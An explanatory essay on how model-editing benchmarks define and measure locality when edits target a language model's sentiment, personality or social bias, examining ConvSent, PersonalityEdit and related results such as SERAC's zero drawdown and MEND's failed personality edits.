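# What Counts as Locality in Benchmarks That Edit a Language Model's Personality, Opinions or Social Bias

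## What does locality mean, and why is it harder to define for an attitude than for a fact?

Model editing changes one specific behaviour of a trained language model without fully retraining it. Developers want it because models make mistakes and because facts change after training ends. A method for making such a change is called an editor. Some editors alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training), some add a memory beside the model, and some work through the prompt. Every edit has to produce the wanted change and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. The second requirement is called locality, though many papers call it specificity.

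Most research on editing language models concerns facts. A smaller body of work edits attitudes: the sentiment a model expresses toward a topic, the personality trait its replies display, or the bias it shows about a social group. The terms and much of the testing in that work come from fact editing.

### Scope, edit success and drawdown

The terms come in a convenient form from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. An edit begins with an edit descriptor, a statement of the wanted change. One of theirs reads "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". (The model would need another edit today: Andy Burnham is prime minister, as LBC's *Andy Burnham hosts Prince William during first Downing Street visit* reports.)

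An input is in scope if the edited model should behave differently on it. For the edit about the prime minister, this includes any rewording of the question and questions that take a step of reasoning, such as which country Johnson governs or whether Theresa May is prime minister. An input is out of scope if the edit should not change the model's behavior on it. One example is a question about which continent Mount Whillans is on.

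For factual questions, edit success (ES) is the share of in-scope inputs on which the edited model gives the desired answer. Drawdown (DD) is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which its answer differs from the original model's. A perfect editor has an ES of one and a DD of zero. If the Johnson edit changes 5 answers out of 100 on unrelated matters, drawdown is 0.05. Changing an out-of-scope answer counts as drawdown even if the original answer was wrong, so if the original model wrongly put Mount Whillans in Europe, a local edit leaves that answer unchanged.

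Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. They therefore give each dataset one rule that supplies in-scope examples and another that supplies out-of-scope examples. A drawdown of zero means only that nothing changed on the examples the out-of-scope rule supplied.

Five editors recur in this literature:

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit itself, for instance on the question with its new answer.
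- MEND trains a small auxiliary network that converts the fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) into a compact weight update.
- ROME, the invention of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treats one middle layer as a store of associations and writes a single new one into it.
- MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, with a penalty for disturbing the others.
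- In-context knowledge editing (IKE) leaves the weights alone and puts demonstrations of the edit into the prompt, as Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, describe it.

### Easy and hard out-of-scope inputs

An out-of-scope input can be very different from the edit or closely resemble it. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the second case with two destroyers, which the questions call submarines. The edit tells the model that USS Lawrence (DD-8) was a Gearing-class destroyer. A hard out-of-scope input asks for the type of USS Sumner (DD-333). Nearly every word matches the edit, but the model's answer should not change. A question about Mount Whillans is an easy out-of-scope input, because an editing method would have to damage the model fairly crudely to change the answer.

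To find many hard inputs, they ranked questions by how similar their sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) were to each edit's. They skipped the fifty nearest, which might have been rewordings of the edit, and drew from the next fifty. The base model was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and each test applied ten edits at once. Drawdown rose from 0.054 on randomly drawn questions to 0.109 on the hard ones for fine-tuning, and from 0.187 to 0.255 for MEND.

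Mitchell and colleagues credit an earlier paper, by Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), with the general warning that drawdown over all out-of-scope inputs is the easier test. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* tests random and near inputs separately. For an edit to the claim "A viper is a vertebrate", a random control might be "Chile is a country". A near control, which the paper calls local neutral, is the claim that a viper is venomous, which concerns the same animal but is logically independent of the edit. On a set of Wikidata facts about people, the paper's best editor left 63.5% of predictions unchanged on random data and only 47.9% on local neutral data. After ten edits in a row, the figures were 27.8% and 7.4%. The model was BART-base, which is tiny by present standards, so the absolute percentages are out of date, but the gap between near and far inputs is still relevant.

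Meng and colleagues built their near inputs differently. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Pierre Curie, area of work, physics). An edit changes the object, for example to medicine. Their dataset, CounterFact, supplies neighbourhood prompts, which keep the relation and the old object but change the subject. In this example, the prompts would be about other physicists, whose area of work should still be physics after the edit. The edited model passes a prompt if it still gives the old object a higher probability than the new one.

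In their example, a model edited with MEND also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. The model edited with ROME still said he worked in astronomy, the same wrong answer the unedited model gave.

Meng and colleagues' results on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, show how much the choice of inputs matters. On zsRE, an older question set whose control facts are sampled at random, the unedited model scored 24.2% and every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Those scores alone would suggest that no editor did any harm. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, however, the unedited model scored 78.1%, ROME 75.4%, fine-tuning 40.4% and MEND 37.9%. Meng and colleagues explain that damage is most likely on closely related subjects, which random sampling seldom includes.

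*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) shows the same pattern in a later model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. When locality was checked with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even the worst editor left the model only 1.17% below its unedited score. Control questions written to test locality separated the editors more clearly.

### Measuring how much has changed

Exact match suits short factual answers. It is no use for a conversation, where many replies would do equally well and a single altered word would count as a change. For such cases Mitchell and colleagues replace it with KL divergence, which compares probabilities:

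KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

Here x is the input and y is a possible continuation, in practice often just the next token (a word or piece of a word). The original model gives y the probability p, and the edited model gives it q. The formula multiplies the logarithm of p/q by p and sums the results over every possible continuation. The total is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the edited model makes formerly likely continuations less likely. Drawdown is the average of this KL divergence over the out-of-scope inputs.

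Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and an edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Exact match shows no change, because "yes" is still the likelier answer. KL divergence is about 0.09 (using natural logarithms), but it doesn't show the direction of a change. Starting from an even split, a move to 80/20 has the same KL divergence as a move to 20/80, so a shift toward worry can get the same score as a shift toward delight.

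The finer measure can give a very different result. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, varying the strength of its penalty for disturbing other facts by a factor of 10,000. The CounterFact-style comparison of old object with new stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while KL divergence ranged from 0.015 to 0.552. At the weakest penalty, the most likely next token changed on about a quarter of the control queries. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that locality should mean the difference between the model before and after the edit, without using a reference answer, which is how Mitchell and colleagues originally defined drawdown.

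### From facts to attitudes

Papers from 2026 still differ over which inputs to use. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses neighbourhood prompts about distinct but related subjects. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) uses prompts that are "semantically independent of the edited fact". *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which edits models that take images as well as text, computes KL divergence on inputs with no semantic relation to the edit. These choices all depend on knowing what is related to an edit and how.

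With a fact, one can usually identify its neighbours, the related facts that an edit should leave unchanged, by varying either the subject or the relation. If an edit changes the awards of the chemist Mary Good, her education is a neighbour because it has the same subject. If an edit changes Curie's field, Millikan's field is a neighbour because it has the same relation. Logic settles many of the remaining cases. For example, an edit that makes Johnson prime minister implies that May no longer is.

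Locality is already harder to define for moral judgements than for facts. Ripa and Davies modelled their benchmark on CounterFact, replacing subject, relation and object with an action, a verb and a judgement. One edit changes "confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to say that it demonstrates self-incrimination, and neighbourhood prompts check that unrelated judgements stay the same. The format carries over well enough, but it can be unclear which judgements an edit should change. Suppose an edit makes the model call keeping promises a sign of self-rigidity rather than reliability. Keeping a promise to a friend in difficult circumstances is an instance of the edited action, so perhaps that judgement should change too. But it is also a different case, which a sensible person might judge differently.

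An attitude has even less structure to go by. Descriptors in this area name a topic and a sentiment, as in ConvSent, the sentiment dataset of Mitchell and colleagues, or a topic and a trait, as in PersonalityEdit, the benchmark from *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023). Take the instruction "be anxious about Coldplay", and put four questions to the edited model:

- What do you think of Radiohead?
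- In which city did Coldplay form?
- How do you feel about large crowds?
- What do you think of Ottawa?

Radiohead is close to the edit in topic because it is also a British rock band, but the model's reply about it should presumably stay the same. Radiohead is the counterpart of USS Sumner.

The question about the city is even closer in topic, since it names Coldplay. But it doesn't ask for an opinion, and an instruction to be anxious doesn't justify changing a fact, so the answer should still give the same city. The descriptor doesn't specify whether the rest of the sentence may sound nervous.

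The crowd question shares no topic word with the edit, but it is near by disposition, meaning a tendency that shows across many topics. It can help show whether the edit has made the model's replies more anxious in general. It is also the question on which people could reasonably disagree. An uneasy reply might be a sensible consequence of the edit, since anxiety about a stadium band might well extend to stadium crowds. Or it might be spillover, an unrequested change outside the edit's scope, because nobody asked for anxiety about crowds. For the prime minister, the scope was the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. That definition doesn't work here, because there is no true answer to how a model that is anxious about Coldplay should feel about crowds. A search by sentence similarity, like the one that found the ships, doesn't help much either, because it would probably rank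 questions about Radiohead well above questions about crowds.

A question about Ottawa, like one about Mount Whillans, is far from the edit by any measure. If the edit changes the model's reply, it has clearly failed, but an unchanged reply is only weak evidence that it succeeded.

With social bias, two questions can also be close because they concern the same group. Suppose an edit should stop a model from assuming that nurses are women. A question about secretaries is on a different topic but may involve the same assumption about women. If the question is about migrant nurses, the occupation is the same but another group is involved. Benchmark designers have to decide whether the edit is allowed to change the answer to either question.

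An attitude edit can be local in two senses. In topic separation, the model's attitude changes on the edited topic but not on other topics. In containment, the edited disposition appears only where the user requested it, whatever the topic.

If a test could cover every topic, the difference between them would nearly disappear, because crowds are a topic too. They would differ only on questions about Coldplay itself. For example, a fearful answer about where the band formed breaks containment without affecting any other topic. But a real test uses a sample, and a sample of bands and cities may include few questions that would readily reveal anxiety. The edited model could give its old replies to every sampled question while its replies about crowds and hospital visits became increasingly fearful.

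The opposite can also happen. Suppose the reply about Radiohead turns into gushing praise after the edit. Topic separation fails because the reply on another topic has changed, and KL divergence rises for the same reason. The praise is spillover, since nobody asked for it, but the anxiety has stayed with Coldplay.

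## How did the first sentiment-editing benchmark decide what should stay the same?

ConvSent, the sentiment dataset that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses topic names to define what should stay the same. After an edit about bananas, the model's opinion of bananas should change, but its replies about every other topic in the dataset should not. This rule is simple to apply because nobody has to judge which attitudes are related. It also means that ConvSent tests whether the model keeps topics separate, mostly using topics unrelated to the edit.

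### Topics, replies and prompts

Mitchell and colleagues collected 15,989 topics. They drew 15,000 entities at random from the question set zsRE, using only entries that begin with a letter, which excluded dates. The other 989 topics are noun phrases, such as "ghost hunting", that GPT-3 generated and the researchers selected by hand.

To get favourable and unfavourable replies for each topic, the researchers prompted the 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot. They asked for its "positive opinion of" a topic, its "negative impression of" it and so on, and sampled ten replies for each sentiment. The replies were noisy, so the researchers relabelled them with a separate sentiment classifier. They then split the data by topic, with 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% (about 800 topics) for testing, so every test topic is new to the editor.

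The edit descriptor has two fields, such as "Topic: singing in the shower" and "Sentiment: positive", which describe the wanted behaviour without supplying a reply. In-scope inputs come from hand-collected templates filled in with the edited topic, such as "How do you feel about singing in the shower?" Out-of-scope inputs are all examples generated from other topics; the paper's example is a request for thoughts on the end of *Game of Thrones*.

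Mitchell and colleagues say they designed ConvSent to try a new kind of descriptor "rather than adding hard in-scope or out-of-scope examples". That was a reasonable choice, since the same paper has two other datasets with hard inputs. But both are about facts, so sentiment editing had no hard example like USS Sumner.

The out-of-scope inputs are demanding in one respect, because they use the same templates as the in-scope ones. "What do you think of vaccines?" differs from "What do you think of bananas?" by a single word, so an edit that made the model negative whenever someone asked for its opinion would increase drawdown.

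The topics are a much less demanding test. A random draw from a pool of people, places and organisations will seldom include anything close to bananas. A few close pairs may turn up by chance, but they aren't labelled, and the score averages them with the rest. Suppose that 10 of 800 test topics were close to an edit, and that the edit changed the replies on 3 of them with a KL divergence of 2 each. Average drawdown would be 0.0075, which a reader could easily mistake for no change.

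For the edit "be anxious about Coldplay", the rule would put Radiohead and Ottawa out of scope. Large crowds would also be out of scope if they were among the topics, so an uneasy reply about them would count as drawdown. In principle, ConvSent therefore settles the disputed case, but whether it tests that case depends on which topics are drawn. The question about where Coldplay formed belongs to neither the in-scope nor the out-of-scope set, because it names the edited topic but doesn't ask for an opinion.

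### Scoring an edit about bananas

Mitchell and colleagues score edit success with the replies they generated in advance. The score multiplies a sentiment term by a topic term:

ES = z_sent · z_topic

z_sent = σ(ℓ⁺_e − ℓ⁻_e)

z_topic = min(1, exp(ℓ⁺_e − ℓ⁺_base))

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to a group of prepared replies. The subscript e stands for the edited model and "base" for the original. The plus sign marks replies with the requested sentiment, which can be negative. If the requested sentiment is dislike of bananas, ℓ⁺ refers to the replies that express dislike. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and zero to 0.5.

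The sentiment term is high when the edited model assigns much more probability to replies with the requested sentiment than to replies with the opposite sentiment. The topic term stays at 1 as long as the requested replies are at least as likely as they were before the edit, and falls toward zero if they become less likely. Without the topic term, an editor could score well by making all sensible replies improbable, as long as it lowered the probability of replies with the wrong sentiment more.

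To illustrate both terms with invented numbers, suppose the original model gives ℓ⁺ = −3 and ℓ⁻ = −2, so it prefers to praise bananas.

| Model after the edit | ℓ⁺ (dislikes bananas) | ℓ⁻ (likes bananas) | Sentiment term | Topic term | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −3 | −2 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Changed as requested | −2 | −4 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Damaged | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

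The paper's example uses BlenderBot with 90 million parameters, a very small model by present standards. Before the edit, it replied that it loved bananas and that they were among its favourite foods. After an edit with the descriptor "Topic: bananas", "Sentiment: negative", it replied in different samples that bananas were too sweet, that it was allergic to them, or that it was not a fan. Mitchell and colleagues note that bananas were the first topic they tried. These replies are only illustrative, since ES depends on the prepared replies and not on what the model writes.

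Drawdown is the average KL divergence over the out-of-scope inputs:

DD = average over x_out of KL( p_base(· | x_out) ‖ p_e(· | x_out) )

For the banana edit, x_out might be the question about vaccines. The original BlenderBot's replies about vaccines were mostly hostile, and one expressed distrust of them. A perfectly local banana edit would leave that hostility unchanged.

### How SERAC works

Mitchell and colleagues built ConvSent partly to test their own editor, SERAC, which leaves the original model's weights alone and surrounds the model with three other components. The edit memory is a list of descriptors. The scope classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. The counterfactual model is a separate language model that replies as the edit requests. After the banana edit, a question passes through the system as follows:

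1. The scope classifier compares the question with every descriptor in the memory and picks the one with the highest probability, β.
2. If β is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model receives the question together with that descriptor and writes the reply.
3. If β is below 0.5, the original model receives the question alone and replies as it always did.

"What do you think of bananas?" should therefore go to the counterfactual model, and "What do you think of vaccines?" to the original one.

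The researchers train the classifier and the counterfactual model separately. The classifier learns from pairs of a descriptor and an input, labelled 1 if the input is in scope and 0 if not. The labels come from the same rule that supplies the test inputs, so on ConvSent the classifier learns to check whether a question is about the topic in the descriptor. It converts the descriptor and the input into embeddings and treats a short distance between them as a sign that the input is in scope. The counterfactual model, another 90-million-parameter BlenderBot, learns to make replies with the requested sentiment more likely and replies with the opposite sentiment less likely.

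### Why a drawdown of zero is easy to get

The comparison on ConvSent included two editors that change weights, MEND and ENN (Editable Neural Networks). ENN prepares a model in advance so that a little fine-tuning can edit it. A third editor, retrieve-and-prompt, uses the same scope classifier as SERAC but has no counterfactual model. When the classifier finds a relevant edit, retrieve-and-prompt adds the descriptor to the original model's prompt. Each test applied five edits at once according to the paper's text, but ten according to its results table.

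| Editor | ES | DD |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.494 | 2.149 |
| ENN | 0.502 | 3.546 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.506 | 0 |
| SERAC | 0.991 | 0 |

MEND and ENN disturbed the other topics a great deal without reliably changing the edited one. With natural logarithms, MEND's KL divergence of 2.149 means that continuations typical of the original model became nearly 9 times less likely on a geometric average. For ENN, the factor is about 35.

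SERAC's drawdown is zero because of its routing. When the classifier sends a question to the original model, p_e and p_base are the same distribution, so the KL divergence is 0. The counterfactual model could be negative about every topic without affecting drawdown, as long as it never answers questions about topics other than the edited one.

Mitchell and colleagues' results on factual questions show how much SERAC's drawdown can depend on its classifier. On their harder question set, the counterfactual model was right on only 12.3% of easy out-of-scope questions and 4.2% of hard ones. SERAC's drawdown was only 0.028, because the classifier sent nearly all of those questions to the original model. A low drawdown for SERAC is therefore good evidence that the classifier works, but hardly any evidence about the model that carries the new attitude.

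Retrieve-and-prompt also had zero drawdown, but its ES was barely above 0.5, which is roughly what an editor scores by doing nothing. If the model doesn't change, the topic term is exactly 1, so ES depends only on sentiment. Let d be the unedited model's preference for positive replies over negative ones on some topic. An edit requesting positive sentiment then scores σ(d), and an edit requesting negative sentiment scores σ(−d), which equals 1 − σ(d). The two scores average 0.5 for any d, so a test with equal numbers of both requests gives an inactive editor an ES of 0.5 and a perfect drawdown of zero.

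Retrieve-and-prompt added the descriptor to the prompt for questions about the edited topic, but the small BlenderBot apparently made little use of it. For other topics, it added no descriptor, so the original model's replies couldn't change.

Later experiments show even more clearly that an editor can score well on locality while barely changing the sentiment. *InstructEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested several editors on ConvSent with GPT2-XL. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a codebook beside the model, scored 40.74 for success, the same as the unedited model, and 100 out of 100 for locality. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) edited Llama2-7b-chat. ROME scored 45.79 out of 100 for edit success and MEMIT scored 44.75, both with a drawdown of 0.00. SERAC had a higher success score of 62.75 but a worse drawdown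 of 0.26. Judged on drawdown alone, ROME and MEMIT, which barely changed the sentiment, would rank above SERAC, which changed it most.

SERAC's original result is much more impressive than an inactive editor's, because it combines zero drawdown with an ES of 0.991. That score requires the edited model to assign replies with the requested sentiment roughly 110 times the per-token probability of replies with the opposite sentiment, so SERAC clearly changed the sentiment on the edited topics. But an editor that reacts only to a topic's name could achieve the same result, and ConvSent has few inputs that would show whether an editor can do more than that.

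### The fact-checking task has a harder test

Mitchell and colleagues did measure how SERAC handles difficult out-of-scope inputs, but on another dataset. In their fact-checking task, the edits are sentences of evidence from Wikipedia revisions, and the model judges whether claims are true. For easy out-of-scope inputs, they sampled claims from other Wikipedia pages. For example, after an edit about coronavirus cases in Idaho, the model should give the same verdict as before on a claim about an Italian footballer's goals.

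The hard out-of-scope inputs are claims closely related to the evidence. In one example, the edit is the claim that the AFC, one of the two conferences in American professional football, sent fewer than half of its teams to the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The hard input is almost the same claim about 1995 to 2017.

The scope classifier was right on 99.3% of the easy inputs but only 70.6% of the hard ones, wrongly sending about three in ten hard claims to the counterfactual model. Mitchell and colleagues identify this as the main source of SERAC's errors on the task. If the dataset had contained only easy inputs, the classifier would have looked nearly perfect.

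The more powerful version of SERAC's classifier reads the edit and the input together. Replacing it with a version that needs less computation, which embeds each separately, raised drawdown on fact-checking from 0.074 to 0.247. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a single embedding may not preserve differences like that between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. SERAC used the separate-embedding version on ConvSent and still had zero drawdown, most likely because it is easy to tell an edit about bananas from an input on an unrelated topic.

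ConvSent doesn't separate easy inputs from hard ones, so nobody can calculate the corresponding pair of figures for sentiment. The fact-checking figures wouldn't carry over directly either. A hard claim in fact-checking resembles the edit in wording and meaning, and the nearest equivalent in ConvSent would be a question about banana bread. But if the edit had made the model fussy, a question about whether it enjoys trying new food could be just as revealing, even though it may look nothing like the descriptor.

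### Did later users change the rule?

Zhang and colleagues introduced the KnowEdit benchmark in *A Comprehensive Study* and ran their experiments with EasyEdit, an open-source editing toolkit. They kept ConvSent's original setting, so out-of-scope examples still come from entities other than the edited one, and the score is still KL divergence.

KnowEdit has a stricter locality test for factual edits. It requires other attributes of the edited subject to stay the same, so an edit to a person's employer should not change that person's birthplace. It has no such check for sentiment edits. It also omits ConvSent from its tests of portability (whether the edited model also reflects the consequences of an edit), on the grounds that the dataset is about specific topics. A question about where bananas grow therefore still belongs to neither set.

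*InstructEdit* also treats other topics as out of scope, but Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of out-of-scope predictions that stay the same after the edit, so the best score is 100 instead of 0. PersonalityEdit applied ConvSent's measures to personality traits.

The most recent of these studies, *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), reports no ConvSent results for out-of-scope inputs. It uses the dataset to make between 1,000 and 10,000 edits on Llama3-8B, Falcon3-10B and Qwen3-14B, and reports only one success score for each method. If each edit had its own topic, 10,000 edits would cover more than half of the dataset, leaving about 6,000 topics on which the model's sentiment should have stayed the same.

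## What did PersonalityEdit treat as outside a personality edit?

PersonalityEdit, the benchmark in *Editing Personality for Large Language Models*, follows ConvSent in treating every topic except the edited one as outside the edit. It replaces ConvSent's positive and negative sentiment with three personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood). For example, an edit that makes a model neurotic about Coldplay should leave its opinions of Radiohead, Ottawa and everything else unchanged.

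Asking a model to be neurotic only about Coldplay is odder than asking it to change its sentiment toward the band. People often dislike one band and enjoy others, so disliking Coldplay has no obvious consequences elsewhere. But neuroticism is a disposition, and a person who was neurotic about Coldplay and calm about everything else would hardly count as neurotic.

### Inner and outer topics

PersonalityEdit is based on the idea in psychology that people's opinions reflect their personalities. Earlier work had given models a general personality by describing a character in the prompt. *Editing Personality for LLMs* (Mao, 2024), a short summary by the benchmark's first author, describes the new task as more fine-grained because it concerns only the trait a model shows in its opinions on a particular topic.

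The researchers also wanted models to express clearer opinions. When they asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about Coldplay, one reply expressed a liking for the band's music but not its songs, and another described the speaker as a "huge Coldplay fan". After an edit toward neuroticism, the model might instead reply, "Sometimes the popularity and hype around Coldplay make me feel a little overwhelmed".

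The edit descriptor is a pair, (t_e, p_e), where t_e is the topic and p_e is the target trait, such as (Coldplay, neuroticism). After this edit, the model's reply to "What do you think of Coldplay?" should show more neuroticism than the original model's reply did. PersonalityEdit calls Coldplay the inner topic and all other topics outer topics. On outer topics, the edited model should keep its original output.

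In the November 2023 version of this definition, the researchers write that inner and outer topics "together comprise the editing scope". Taken literally, this puts every topic in scope, which makes no sense if the outer topics are supposed to stay the same. The later version drops this confusing phrase but doesn't change the test, because the outer topics had served as out-of-scope inputs all along.

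The argument for this boundary is the same as for ConvSent. A personality edit names its topic, so the researchers describe its scope as "straightforward". Because the topic sets the boundary, every topic in the dataset can serve as a control for every other.

The rule also suits the researchers' aim of customising models precisely for different users and situations. Someone who asks for a change in how a model talks about one topic has not agreed to changes elsewhere.

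### How the researchers built the dataset

PersonalityEdit took its topics from ConvSent's pool. It kept those with more than 5,000 Wikipedia page views, because earlier work had found that language models give better answers about popular topics. For comparison, Coldplay's page had more than 20,000 views in September 2021. PersonalityEdit then sampled 2,000 of the remaining topics, following their distribution of popularity.

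This filter affects which controls are available. Most of the paper's example topics are people, places, bands or football clubs, such as Susan Sontag, Friedrichshafen, Modern Talking and Shakhtar Donetsk. Topics like these can show whether a model's opinions of famous things have changed. They are less likely to show that the model has become prone to worry, because few people have reason to worry about them.

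GPT-4 wrote the replies. The researchers worried that broad traits would turn into simple expressions of emotion, as in ConvSent, so they divided each trait into narrower facets. For example, anxiety and depression are facets of neuroticism, and excitement-seeking is a facet of extraversion. The prompt told GPT-4 to answer as a person with a given facet and then asked what it thought of the topic.

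The paper illustrates the result with Arras, a town in northern France:

- For extraversion, with the facet of assertiveness, the reply recommends Arras and promises that the visitor won't be disappointed.
- For agreeableness, with the facet of morality, the reply values the town as a chance to appreciate the past and make better decisions for the future.
- For neuroticism, with the facet of depression, the reply admits that Arras might be beautiful, but adds that "sometimes even beautiful places don't manage to bring happiness".

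The neurotic reply about Arras expresses a gloomy view of beautiful places in general. Another example, about bread, is even broader, complaining that "now everything just tastes bland". These are the target replies for the edited topic, yet an edited model would be penalized for applying the same gloom to other towns or foods. The scope rule therefore confines the edit to a topic, even though some of the reference replies express a much broader attitude.

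Before generating the full dataset, the researchers produced replies for 200 topics and checked them by hand. They trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa on the replies for 180 of these topics, and it identified the intended trait in 95.5% of the replies for the other 20. They then used the classifier to discard later GPT-4 replies that didn't match their intended trait, and graduate students in the laboratory checked a further sample.

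The final dataset is split by topic, as ConvSent is, with 1,600 topics for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Each topic has nine replies, for totals of 14,400, 1,800 and 1,800. Replies average about 42 tokens.

### Why there are only three traits

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five, which are the three traits in PersonalityEdit plus conscientiousness and openness to experience. The researchers left out these two after a trial on 30 topics. For each topic, they had a reply written that was meant to express each trait, and then scored every reply for all five traits.

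Replies written to express extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism or openness often scored high for conscientiousness too, sometimes higher than for the intended trait. Openness also overlapped with agreeableness. After reading several dozen cases, the researchers decided that agreeable replies were easier to distinguish from the rest, so they kept agreeableness and dropped openness.

This choice makes it easier to tell whether an edit produced the requested trait, but it is less helpful for measuring locality. In the trial, some replies expressed an unrequested trait alongside the requested one, so the researchers removed the traits for which this was most noticeable. If an edit toward extraversion also makes a model's opinion of Coldplay sound more conscientious, the benchmark has no label for the second change.

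### What the five metrics measure

Each edit receives five scores. Only drawdown concerns the outer topics.

| Metric | Topic tested | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (ES) | Edited topic | Whether prepared replies with the target trait are more probable than replies with other traits |
| Drawdown (DD) | Other topics | KL divergence between the original model and the edited one |
| Accuracy | Edited topic | How often a classifier finds the target trait in the model's own replies |
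| Target Personality Edit Index (TPEI) | Edited topic | How far the edit moves the model's own replies toward the target trait, according to the classifier |
| Personality Adjective Evaluation (PAE) | Edited topic | How much GPT-4's rating of the target trait rises after the edit |

PersonalityEdit adapts its edit success (ES) and drawdown (DD) metrics from ConvSent, replacing sentiments with traits and using GPT-4's replies as the prepared text. Its formula for drawdown averages over outer topics, but it doesn't specify how many to draw for each edit or how to average over the tokens in a reply. Two implementations could therefore produce different drawdowns for the same edited model.

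The other three metrics use replies the model generates. Mao explains that scores based on token probabilities can be inaccurate for personality, and that the best evidence is the text an edited model generates.

To measure accuracy, the researchers trained a second RoBERTa classifier on the benchmark's training replies. The edited model writes several replies about its edited topic, and accuracy is the share that the classifier assigns to the target trait. The classifier labeled 97.75% of the benchmark's test replies correctly. But GPT-4 wrote those replies to display one trait clearly, so the classifier may be less reliable on an edited model's vaguer replies.

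TPEI uses the same classifier to compare replies from before and after the edit:

TPEI = −[cross(p′_e, p_e) − cross(p′_b, p_e)]

Here p_e is the target trait, and p′_e and p′_b are the classifier's predictions for the edited and original models' replies. "Cross" is cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target trait. If the classifier gives neuroticism a probability of 0.2 for the original reply about Coldplay and 0.6 for the edited one, the cross-entropy falls from about 1.61 to 0.51, so TPEI is 1.10. A positive value means the reply has moved toward the target trait.

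GPT-4 rates from 1 to 5 how well a list of adjectives describing the target trait fits the opinion in a reply. For neuroticism, the adjectives include tense, nervous, angry and discontented. PAE is the edited reply's rating minus the original's. In one case, the original model called itself a huge fan of Shakhtar Donetsk, while the edited model couldn't "muster up any enthusiasm". GPT-4's rating for neuroticism rose from 3 to 4, and the human rating rose from 2 to 4.

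The researchers compared GPT-4 with human raters on 30 pairs of replies. GPT-4's average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.83 after the edits, while the human average rose from 3.00 to 4.17. Both averages moved in the requested direction, but the human average moved almost twice as far. GPT-4 often chose the middle rating of 3, even for replies that people thought clearly showed a trait or clearly contradicted it. PAE may therefore understate how much an edit has changed a reply.

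PersonalityEdit has four ways to test whether a particular trait has become stronger on the edited topic, but for the outer topics it uses only KL divergence, which can't identify the new attitude.

The dataset already contains most of what a more informative test would need. The outer topics also have prepared replies for different traits, so ES's comparison between traits could be applied to a question about Radiohead before and after the Coldplay edit. The classifier could also label the model's own replies about other topics. Those labels would need to be compared before and after the edit, because the classifier has no neutral category and the researchers found that unedited models already tended toward extraversion and neuroticism.

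### Low drawdown and failed edits

The researchers tested MEND, SERAC, IKE and a plain prompt on GPT-J and on the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. The results are history as a guide to what models can do, but they show a weakness in the scoring that doesn't depend on the age of the model. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat in the later version of the paper, where drawdown is multiplied by 100:

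| Editor | DD × 100 (lower is better) | Accuracy, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.22 | Not reported |
| MEND | 0.79 | 29.82 |
| IKE | 14.11 | 72.00 |
| Plain prompt | 23.83 | 68.50 |

SERAC and MEND score far better than the other methods on drawdown, but both had problems generating text. SERAC, which passes questions about the edited topic to a small additional model, had trouble producing complete sentences. MEND sometimes produced gibberish. For example, after an edit toward neuroticism about Ratt, an American rock band, the model replied with stray letters and question marks.

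MEND's accuracy was only 29.82%, even after the researchers removed its incoherent replies. Random guessing among three traits would be right about 33% of the time, so this score is no evidence that MEND produced the requested personality. Its low drawdown may still be correct, because the nonsense in the paper's examples came in reply to questions about the edited topic, which drawdown doesn't include. MEND damaged the model's replies about Ratt and left its predictions on other topics almost unchanged. But since the edited model couldn't express neuroticism about Ratt, the low drawdown is very little evidence about whether neuroticism would stay confined to that topic.

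MEND and SERAC also have an advantage on the first two metrics, ES and DD, because both editors train on losses that depend on the model's token probabilities, and these metrics are calculated from token probabilities. The researchers consider this the likely reason for the editors' good scores and recommend separating the training objective from the evaluation metrics.

### What happened as MEND trained for longer

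A further experiment, which tested MEND on GPT-J after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 training steps, shows the problem more directly. Between the first test and the last, drawdown fell from 0.0451 to 0.0129 and ES rose from 0.5298 to 0.5634, so the editor seemed to be improving on both measures. But accuracy moved between 30% and 36% without a clear trend and ended at 31.5%, close to chance.

The text didn't show much change either. The researchers report that most outputs kept their original personality type. In one example, before an edit toward neuroticism, the model said it loved Santa Monica's beach, pier and people. After the edit, it described a beautiful city with a lot of history and culture. The second reply was less enthusiastic, but it didn't sound neurotic.

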